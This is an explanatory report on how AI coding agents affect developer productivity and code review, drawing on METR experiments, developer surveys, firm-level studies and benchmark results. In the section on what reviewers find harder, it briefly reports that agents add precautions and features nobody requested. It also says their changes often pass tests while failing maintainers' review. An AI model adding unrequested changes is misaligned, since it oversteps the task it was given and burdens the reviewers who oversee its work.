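Experience is a third difference. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gain at the three companies came mostly from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all. It also cites a review of 39 studies, which found that the effect of AI depends strongly on the type of task, the developer's experience and how well they know the codebase. The slowdown that METR measured is therefore less of an outlier than it seems, because all the participants were experts in their own projects.

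Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, conjecture that the age of the code explains most of the disagreement, with AI bringing real gains on new code and smaller gains or even losses on mature codebases. None of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this. METR's follow-up experiment provides weak evidence against the conjecture. The newly recruited developers included people with smaller and younger projects, yet they saved less time than the returning ones. However, the confidence intervals overlap a lot, and the two groups also differ in other ways.

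Junior developers see larger gains from AI but may learn less. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an experiment in which coders used a software library (ready-made code for use in other programs) and then took a quiz on it. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower than those without it, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. Coders who asked the AI questions, rather than just having it write code, generally did better. The quiz came right after one task, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts over a career. If it does, developers who save time on writing code would find it harder to check what the AI writes.

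### The follow-up with late-2025 tools

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with the same method and newer tools. Coding agents had meanwhile become common. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases.

METR (2026) reports its results as changes in time, so a negative figure means faster work. It estimates a change of −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). These are equivalent to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

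METR calls the experiment only very weak evidence of how much developers have sped up, and thinks it probably underestimates the gain. The main reason is selection effects, which arise when the people or tasks left out of a study differ from those in it. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, so the experiment lacks many of the people who expect the most from AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

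Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Some were also less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

A deliberately extreme example shows how much missing tasks could bias the result. Suppose a developer has eight one-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two five-hour tasks on which it saves 80%. All ten would take 18 hours by hand and 9.6 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the experiment will show a saving of 5%. METR believes that a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias.

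METR's argument assumes that the missing tasks are ones where AI helps more. The evidence for this is fairly good, because developers in the first trial could tell which tasks suited AI even though they overestimated the savings. TFD's (2026) reanalysis of the follow-up data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found the same pattern. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who benefited most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

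TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that the missing ones resembled those with the highest gains. This raised the overall speedup to about 20%. TFD chose values that lean towards high speedups and does not present the result as a best guess. The true speedup could still be higher, because a task that AI shortens from twenty hours to two may have no equivalent among the tasks that developers were willing to submit. Some of the missing tasks may also be Cadillac tasks, where saving a lot of time adds little value.

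Better tools may not explain all of the change from 19% slower to 18% faster in under a year. Only ten of the original sixteen developers came back, they worked on different tasks, and both estimates are imprecise. METR does believe, mostly from talking to participants, that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. Newer agents have since replaced those of late 2025, so neither experiment measures the tools developers use now.

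### Several agents at once

Developers' waits for the AI used to be too short for other work. One developer in the first trial never waited more than about 20 seconds, while another browsed Twitter during waits that could last a few minutes. An agent that works for an hour leaves the developer enough time to do another task or start a second agent.

Working time is hard to log when a developer does other work while an agent runs. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes describing an invoice fix to an agent, works on a tax report for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then checks the fix for 15. The fix took an hour from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's time. Logging the full hour would count the work on the tax report as part of the invoice fix. Some participants in METR's follow-up said they found it hard to log their time for this reason, and METR considers the times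 unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

Records of real work avoid some of these problems. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent. To measure the time spent, it counted every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message, but only once if they were directing several agents. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

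This method accounts for only part of the overhead. Failed attempts add nothing to the estimated time without AI, but the time a person spends on them still counts, so the ratio reflects some of the prompting and rework. The method is more likely to miss time spent checking. If someone reads a diff for half an hour without messaging the agent, much of that time may not count. The method can also overcount, since a single short message makes a whole ten minutes count. It leaves out code review by colleagues and repairs in later months.

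METR describes the figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. GPT-5 usually gave longer estimates than people did for the same work. In 34 comparisons, it was typically off by a factor of two to three. Several staff members estimated their own savings, and all of their estimates were lower than the calculated ones. Some of the work was also optional. METR examined eight pull requests from one person, and about half would not have existed without AI.

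The ratio covers only the hours people spend with Claude Code. METR describes a researcher who codes for four hours at 4x and spends another four in meetings. The coding would have taken 16 hours by hand, so the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8, a gain of 2.5x. The 2.5x figure counts everything the researcher did with AI, including tasks they might otherwise have skipped. If the researcher had spent half of the old working day on coding and taken on no extra tasks, Amdahl's law would give a gain of only 1.6x.

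The staff members who ran more agents at once mostly saved more time:

| Staff member | Average number of main agents running | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6x |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3x |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1x |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9x |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3x |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2x |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1x |

Staff member A often keeps more than ten terminal windows open and moves between projects while agents work. A writes detailed plans with instructions for verifying the work, and some agents can then run for one to three hours or more without help. In A's most extreme session, which had a ratio of 196x, A used two messages to have an agent evaluate 23 software tools, which GPT-5 estimated would take a person 13 hours.

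Filling the waits can't fully explain A's savings, because A runs about twice as many agents as G but saves more than five times as much time by this measure. Better plans may make each agent more useful, or A may choose tasks that suit agents especially well. GPT-5's estimates of how long A's tasks would take by hand may also be too high. With seven people and no random assignment, METR can't separate these possibilities.

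A also spends less time waiting and more time specifying tasks. After the first trial, the browser project's maintainer similarly concluded that it would be better to write detailed task descriptions in advance and run all nine AI tasks at the same time. An agent getting stuck for half an hour wouldn't matter, because the maintainer would be busy reviewing the others' work. Checking would then take up most of the developer's day.

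### What developers say about debugging AI code

Surveys reach far more people than experiments do, but the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. Surveys are therefore better evidence of what people find laborious than of how much time AI saves them.

Developers complain most often about code that is nearly correct. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% of developers were frustrated by AI solutions that were almost right (VentureBeat, *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax*, 2025), and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took longer than they expected. Nearly correct code takes longer to deal with than obviously broken code because a developer has to study it to find the fault.

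Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits if companies believe that checking is a problem. Almost all the developers (95%) spent some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial. Reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code for 38% of developers, and less for 27%.

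Sonar also asked about "toil", meaning frustrating work that gets in the way of productivity. Three quarters of the developers said that AI reduced it. Yet those who used AI many times a day and those who used it occasionally both spent around 24% of their week on toil. The frequent users were more likely to name correcting or rewriting AI code as a main source of toil (25% against 15%), and less likely to name debugging badly documented code or finding their way around existing systems. This compares different people at one point in time, so it doesn't show that any individual's toil stayed the same after they took up AI. Developers with messier codebases may use AI more.

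In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and 12% did not trust it for most work tasks. Stack Overflow reports that 87% had some trust in AI output, up from 31% the year before. But the 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, so it is weak evidence that developers can check less.

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 61% of respondents said they use AI for debugging, and 67% said they use it to write code in areas they know well. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down most on familiar code. Either the tools have improved enough to help there, or many people still use AI where it saves them the least time.

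In an autumn 2026 survey by Atlassian, which sells software for development teams, 26% of developers said that AI saved them ten or more hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. Engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output.

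The fall is surprising because the tools improved over that year, and METR's experiments suggest that developers were gaining more from AI. Checking and correcting may have used up more of the savings as people gave agents larger tasks. But developers may also have forgotten how long their work used to take, or stopped counting the extra work they get done as time saved. A survey of impressions isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

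InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey for Undo, which found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo sells debugging tools, so, like Sonar, it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the finding is consistent with the screen recordings from METR's first trial, in which developers using AI spent less time writing code and more time directing the AI and dealing with its output.

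Developers can also save time by checking less. Only 48% of developers in Sonar's survey fully agreed that they always check AI-assisted code before committing it. Many of the others probably check most of the time, but when they don't, the colleague who reviews the pull request has to find the errors.

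## Review by colleagues, and the queue it creates

Coding agents let developers open more pull requests, and each may need more correction than before. The extra reviewing falls on a small group, because a useful review usually requires someone who knows that part of the code.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits from that answer. But O'Reilly reports that an engineering director at Anthropic gave a similar account of the Claude Code team in June 2026.

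CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, points to another cause. Product managers used to reject weak ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, the reviewer may be the first person to ask whether a change is worth having.

### Why waiting time rises faster than volume

Suppose one engineer reviews every change to the accounting program's export code and can get through ten a day alongside other work. If changes arrive at random moments and some take much longer to read than others, a standard formula gives the average time from submission to the end of the review, in working days:

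1 / (*C* − *A*)

*C* is the number of reviews the engineer can do in a day, and *A* is the number of changes that arrive. The table gives the results in hours, at eight hours per working day.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to a finished review | The same, if each review takes 10% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 7 | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 8 | 4.0 hours | 7.3 hours |
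| 9 | 8.0 hours | 88 hours |
| 9.5 | 16 hours | Keeps growing |

Going from six changes a day to nine raises volume by 50% but quadruples the time each change takes to get through review. A reviewer with time to spare clears a sudden batch of changes within hours, but one close to capacity is still busy with it when the next batch arrives. If each review also takes 10% longer, perhaps because the code is less familiar, the average time at nine changes a day rises from one working day to eleven.

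Changes the reviewer sends back rejoin the queue. If a share *r* of reviews send the change back, each change needs 1 / (1 − *r*) reviews on average. With six new changes a day and 20% sent back, the reviewer does 7.5 reviews a day. With 40% sent back, the reviewer has to do ten, which is the most they can manage. The queue then keeps growing, even though the number of new changes hasn't increased.

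Other engineers' spare time doesn't help if they don't know the code. Suppose two engineers can each do ten reviews a day, but one knows only the export code and receives nine changes a day, while the other knows only the tax code and receives three. Export changes then take an average of 8 hours to get through review, and tax changes take a little over one. If both engineers knew both parts equally well and shared a single queue, the average for all twelve changes would be an hour and a quarter.

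Teams depend on reviewers who know the code. Chen and Stratton found that someone already familiar with the code carried out about 83% of reviews, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

The formula assumes that nobody reacts to the queue, but reviewers can skim, authors can hold changes back, and managers can move people from coding to review. The increase in review time after a company adopts agents therefore has to be measured rather than calculated from the formula.

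### What happened at companies that adopted agents

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, analyzed records from Jellyfish, which makes software that companies use to track their engineers' work. The records combine code changes, issues, calendars and staff lists, and include data on the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The study has several versions with different numbers. Jellyfish described a preliminary version that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 companies, from January 2021 to March 2026.

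Chen and Stratton use staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change in output at firms that adopt AI agents with the change at firms that have not yet adopted them. The comparison is needed because an adopting firm's output might have grown anyway. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between those months, weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 140 at the first firm and from 100 to 115 at the second. The method treats 15 of the first firm's 40 extra pull requests as growth that would have happened anyway and attributes the other 25 to agents. "Staggered" refers to the different adoption dates, which allow many such comparisons.

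The calculation is right only if both firms would have followed the same trend without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small trials delay adoption by very different amounts, for reasons largely unrelated to a firm's growth. But if firms reorganise their teams or change their review rules when they adopt agents, the method also attributes the effects of those changes to agents.

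In the August text, coding assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant. These are averages across whole firms, including engineers who did not use the tools, so the increases were probably larger among users.

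Neither kind of tool significantly raised the number of issues resolved or projects completed. For agents, Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Issues might have become larger, which would hide a real gain, so they used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time did not change.

The firms could also have used the extra speed to produce the same output with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, but their estimate for engineers is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

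After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code, mais pas davantage*, a French news report on the study, says that review time rose 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled. Chen and Stratton explain the pattern with a model in which AI affects the quality of a draft as well as the speed of writing it. If drafts arrive faster but need more correction, review can absorb much of the gain.

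Chen and Stratton revised the study in November 2026. Woodruff, who read the revision, reports that it covers 445 million events and 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data to August 2026.

| Effect of adopting agents | August text | November revision, as Woodruff reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Issues resolved | No significant change | 13.7% more (borderline significant) |
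| Time from submission to approval | Longer | 56.1% longer |
| Comments per change | More | 38.6% more |

The November estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the 12% that the August version ruled out. Agents may have improved during the five additional months, or firms may have learned to use them well. But the set of firms also changed, so the difference between the versions is weak evidence that the gains are growing. Even in the November figures, less than a third of the increase in code shows up as finished work, and firms merge or discard about 19% more pull requests for each issue they resolve.

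Woodruff also reports that time spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7%, while time spent on review rose by 43.4%. If both figures refer to hours, a team that used to spend 300 hours a week coding and 80 reviewing would now spend about 232 and 115. The extra 35 hours of review would offset about half of the 68 hours saved on coding. The fraction depends on how the team previously divided its time between coding and review.

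The 43.4% rise is smaller than other figures in the revision might suggest. There were 35.7% more pull requests, and each spent 58.5% more time in active review, so total review time should have more than doubled. The difference is probably because "active review" measures elapsed time after a reviewer starts, including hours when the reviewer is doing something else or the author is making corrections.

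Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued that most teams cope with AI-written code by approving it without reading it properly, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. Woodruff now thinks reviewers are catching the additional errors and that this makes the queue longer. That explanation fits the data, but Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages. A fault like the one in the tax report would also take months to appear in bug reports.

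Chen and Stratton simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year. Both figures extrapolate from a model of 2021 to 2026, when agents were new and improving quickly, so they are better evidence of how much output depends on review than of its level in 2031.

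### From code written to software released

Public code shows a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using Microsoft's internal data to see when each one first used an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers from the same week would have been less reliable, because many developers who appear not to use AI use it privately.

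Their estimates combine three kinds of tool: assistants, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three increased their activity by these factors:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the last figure leaves out agents that work alone because they cannot release software themselves. The fairest comparison therefore sets releases against the commits of developers who used only the other two kinds of tool. The gap is still large, with commits rising to 2.4x and releases to 1.3x.

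Demirer and colleagues summarise how strongly human work limits the gain with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort, as in the earlier example where agents produced ten changes and the reviewer could handle eight. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to that extreme. If code and human effort matter equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

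output = [½ × *code*⁻³ + ½ × *effort*⁻³]^(−1/3)

where 1 is the starting level of each. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times the code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. The equal weights are only an illustration, but with any weights the gain soon levels off.

Review is only one of the human stages that could hold back releases. Many public projects have a single developer and no reviewer, so testing, polishing and deciding what to release must explain part of the gap. Developers may also put more changes into each release, in which case the release count understates the growth in finished software. Quartz (2026) adds that code can take weeks or months to ship, so some releases may not have happened yet.

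More releases do not necessarily mean more value. Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them. The marketplace data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

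### What reviewers find harder

In 2026, Kaia Newman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied how AI has changed the reviewer's work at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had unusually heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Of the respondents, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier.

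The survey also asked how often reviewers met particular problems compared with the time before AI-assisted coding. The remaining respondents saw no change.

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
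| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The code broke conventions of style or architecture | 33% | 34% |
| The description left out needed context | 20% | 47% |

At a glance, pull requests mostly look as good as they did before, or better. Their descriptions are fuller, they usually include some tests, and their code follows the conventions about as often. The problems that have become more common are ones a reviewer finds only by studying the change or questioning its author. A tidy pull request used to suggest that its author had been careful, but an agent produces one whether or not anyone has thought about the change.

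One interviewee described a change that fixed the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Changes like this can pass every test, and recognising the damage requires knowing how the rest of the program works.

Review takes longer when the reviewer doesn't know what the author intended. Agents tend to add precautions and features that nobody requested, and the reviewer has to work out whether the author wanted them. One interviewee often asks "do we mean to do that?" and is often told no. Authors who have not read their own code cannot answer such questions. Another interviewee spent much of a review coaching an agent through the code's author, who passed the comments to the agent and sent back the results. The reviewer was spending time on corrections that the author would normally make.

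Reviewers have also lost the shortcut of reading a trusted colleague's code less closely than a newcomer's. A colleague's record is a poor guide if an agent wrote the change and the colleague barely looked at it. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as they once reviewed only an intern's.

Pressure from authors and managers discourages that scrutiny. Among respondents, 42% felt more pressure to review quickly than before, while 13% felt less. One interviewee said authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned a target of merging three pull requests a week, which rewards submitting code but not reading it. Review left 56% of respondents more mentally drained than before, and 53% had less patience for it.

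The survey measures impressions at one company, and only 9% of the people invited took part. It also contradicts the interviews in places. Interviewees complained that code authors repeated mistakes and ignored review comments, but survey respondents reported seeing both problems less often than before AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads, some of whom work on old code that AI handles badly, may be affected most.

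Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for review, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up than the rest. This suggests that the tools had not removed the bottleneck by the summer of 2026. It doesn't show that they are useless, because being overloaded may be what leads people to try AI review.

### Whether reviewers read closely or wave changes through

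In the November revision of Chen and Stratton's study, reviewers take longer and comment more after their firm adopts agents, which suggests that they read more closely. The reviewers Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed, however, more often felt they had not been thorough enough. Both can be true if AI-written changes need extra attention and reviewers give them some of it, but not enough.

The evidence from public projects is less settled. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined how people on GitHub review pull requests written by agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for pull requests by people. However, the paper cites another study in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less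 over time.

The answer also depends on whom researchers count as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. The equivalent figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Both definitions are reasonable, so researchers can't tell from counts of reviews whether human oversight is becoming stronger or weaker.

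Agarwal and colleagues therefore studied what practitioners say about the causes. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the arguments in a sample of 3,100, and then worked by hand from the labels to build a causal theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Its main claim is that whether AI makes software better or worse depends on the expertise of the team's members and how the team organises review.

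The theory draws on opinions, some from companies that sell review tools and some possibly written by language models, so its claims are hypotheses to test. But it may explain why studies disagree. A team whose reviewers know the code and have time to read it may catch most of an agent's mistakes, while a team using the same agent may merge them if its reviewers have neither the knowledge nor the time.

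### Poorer drafts, sheer volume or stricter rules

Longer reviews have at least three possible causes, and each calls for a different remedy. There may be more pull requests, the drafts may have become worse, or companies may have tightened their rules about who can approve a change.

Volume almost certainly plays a part. In the November figures, changes waited 59.9% longer before a reviewer started on them, and the queue formula predicts longer waits when more changes arrive. But volume alone gives reviewers no reason to write more comments on each change or to send a larger share back, and busy reviewers would be more likely to do less of both.

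Larger changes could attract more comments even if the code were just as good. But at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, lines of code rose only slightly faster than pull requests, which works out to about 6% more lines per pull request in both versions. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August text, likewise says that pull requests stayed the same size and concludes that the drafts got worse. The small change in size is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which 60% of reviewers met oversized changes more often. Very large changes may have become more common without raising the average much, or the company in the survey may be unusual.

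AI tools may have written some of the extra comments. In the November revision, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools. Agarwal and colleagues warn that review looks more thorough than it is when researchers count automated comments together with human ones. Woodruff reports that people still write most of the comments, but AI tools could still account for the whole increase. If a change used to get ten comments and now gets almost fourteen, people would have written over 70% of them even if AI tools wrote all the additional ones.

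Poorer drafts would explain both why more changes need revision and why they attract more comments. The survey supports this explanation, since reviewers more often meet code that is subtly wrong and authors who cannot explain it. This does not necessarily mean that agents write worse code than people. An agent's first draft could be as good as a person's. The difference may be that a person who codes by hand usually corrects several drafts before anyone else sees one, while a person with an agent can submit the first.

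There is little evidence of stricter review rules. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed for the November revision said that AI-written code had caused outages and that the company now required a senior engineer to approve it. A junior engineer quoted by Pipeline Mag worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and got a review about once a week. A rule like this lowers *C* in the queue formula, so the wait grows even if the number and quality of changes stay the same.

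If many firms tightened their approval rules soon after adopting agents, Chen and Stratton's method would count the resulting delays as an effect of agents. The delays would still be overhead if mistakes in AI-written code had prompted the rules, but relaxing the rules for low-risk changes would reduce them even if the drafts did not improve. Data on when each firm changed its rules would show how much those changes affect the estimate. On present evidence, volume and weaker drafts both contribute to review delays, but nobody has measured their shares.

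### Changing how teams submit and review work

Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked respondents which remedies their teams had tried and which two had helped most. The table shows most of the remedies they listed.

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Ranked it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for and why they made it that way | 36% | 26% |
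| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors ask for review only once the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team has a standard way of finding the right reviewer | 26% | 12% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Authors say how they made the change and how well they understand it | 18% | 10% |
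| The team holds meetings about good review habits | 22% | 3% |

The most popular remedies give work back to the author. This makes sense if weak drafts are a large part of the problem, because the author can remove errors before they reach the queue. Almost three quarters of people who had seen authors explain their changes ranked this among the most helpful remedies, as did about two thirds of those who had seen authors check their own changes. Assigning more people or hours is common, but only about a third of those who had seen it tried ranked it that highly. These fractions are rough, since people who had seen only one or two remedies had little to choose from. The survey records what people found helpful, and nobody has yet tested whether the remedies shorten the queue.

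In the earlier example, with six new changes a day and 40% sent back, the engineer has to do ten reviews a day. If self-checking cuts the share sent back to 20%, that drops to 7.5 reviews. At 12 minutes a review, this saves the engineer 30 minutes a day, or five minutes for each new change. If authors spend ten minutes checking each change, the team spends more time in total than before. Self-checking may still be worthwhile, because the queue stops growing and changes take about half a working day to get through review.

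Explaining a change takes the author less time if the explanation already exists. One manager in the interviews asks developers to submit their code with a written plan that gives the design and the reasons for it. A developer who delegates to an agent often has to write such a plan anyway, so the time spent on it can also shorten the review. The reviewer can first decide whether the plan is sensible and then check whether the code follows it.

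Written knowledge about the codebase can help the agent as well as the reviewer, since an agent that knows the team's conventions makes fewer mistakes that need correcting. But one interviewee found that agents interpreted recorded decisions more strictly than anyone had intended, which created more friction.

Interviewees disagreed about whether authors should disclose that they used AI. One checks every condition in human-written code, because people make logic errors. When another learns that an agent wrote the whole change, they also ask whether it is the right change. Others find AI labels useless or hard to apply, because most changes now mix human and AI work.

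Reviewers have meanwhile adapted on their own. Of those surveyed, 57% had become more selective about what they look at within a change, 40% sorted their queue by importance, and 34% set aside more time for review. Being selective saves time on every review, but the reviewer has to guess correctly which parts are safe to skip.

Companies can also make teams smaller and shift staff towards merging, releasing and maintaining software, as Demirer suggests in Eastwood's article. This helps with review only if the people who move know the code. As in the example with two engineers, a team gains most when several people can review each part of the program.

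People have gained that knowledge partly through review, but this may be changing. In the survey, 62% said that review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee who used to train engineers through review comments now feels like a go-between for their language models. Respondents were evenly divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase. If fewer engineers learn the code this way, companies will have fewer people who can review it.

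## What tests and AI reviewers can take over from human readers

If too few people know the code well enough to review it, a team can automate part of the checking. Automated tests already do some of it, and AI reviewers can read a change and comment on it as a colleague would. A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification on every possible input. How much human time these methods save depends on what they miss, because someone still has to look for it.

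### Code that passes its tests

A test catches any fault that changes the output for the inputs it covers. It misses faults on inputs nobody thought to test, and it can't show whether the code is readable. METR measured how much this leaves for people to find, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the issue and the codebase from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that hidden tests then check that the issue is fixed and that existing features still work.

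METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. The AI agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions, without knowing if a person or an AI had written it.

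Decisions about whether to merge a change are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a full score, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its changes. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

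The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. Better tests could catch many of the breakages and failed fixes, but hardly any of the problems with style and structure.

The length of task an agent seems able to handle also depends heavily on who or what judges its work. When tests were the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 50 minutes. That length fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about task lengths based on automatic scoring alone.

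The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to feedback, whereas a human contributor usually can. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The maintainers were lenient about missing tests, which they would normally ask for but ignored in this study. Rejected code needed at least one more round of correction, but was not necessarily worthless.

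### Whether merge rates are catching up

Across the five models, test scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR calls this only weak evidence of a growing gap. The difference isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, and it shrinks when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. It also doesn't appear in the scikit-learn results.

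Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a bolder conclusion from the same data. It compares three ways of predicting each model's merge rate from those of the others: a rising line, a single step up and a flat line. The flat line predicts best, and the post concludes that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Five data points are too few to support that. A rising line requires estimating a slope as well as a level, so with so little data it can predict worse than a flat line even if the true rate is rising. Merge rates also don't capture some progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, for instance, the rate barely changed, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

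The closest newer evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of open-source projects turned their standards into detailed criteria. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

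In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning, but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. A test of the printed text can't detect this flaw, but the maintainer would refuse to merge the code because of it.

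FrontierCode also automates some checks that reviewers make by reading. It limits which files an agent may change, and it runs the agent's tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. The second check catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. It would not catch the misread midnight invoice, because a test based on the same misreading can still fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

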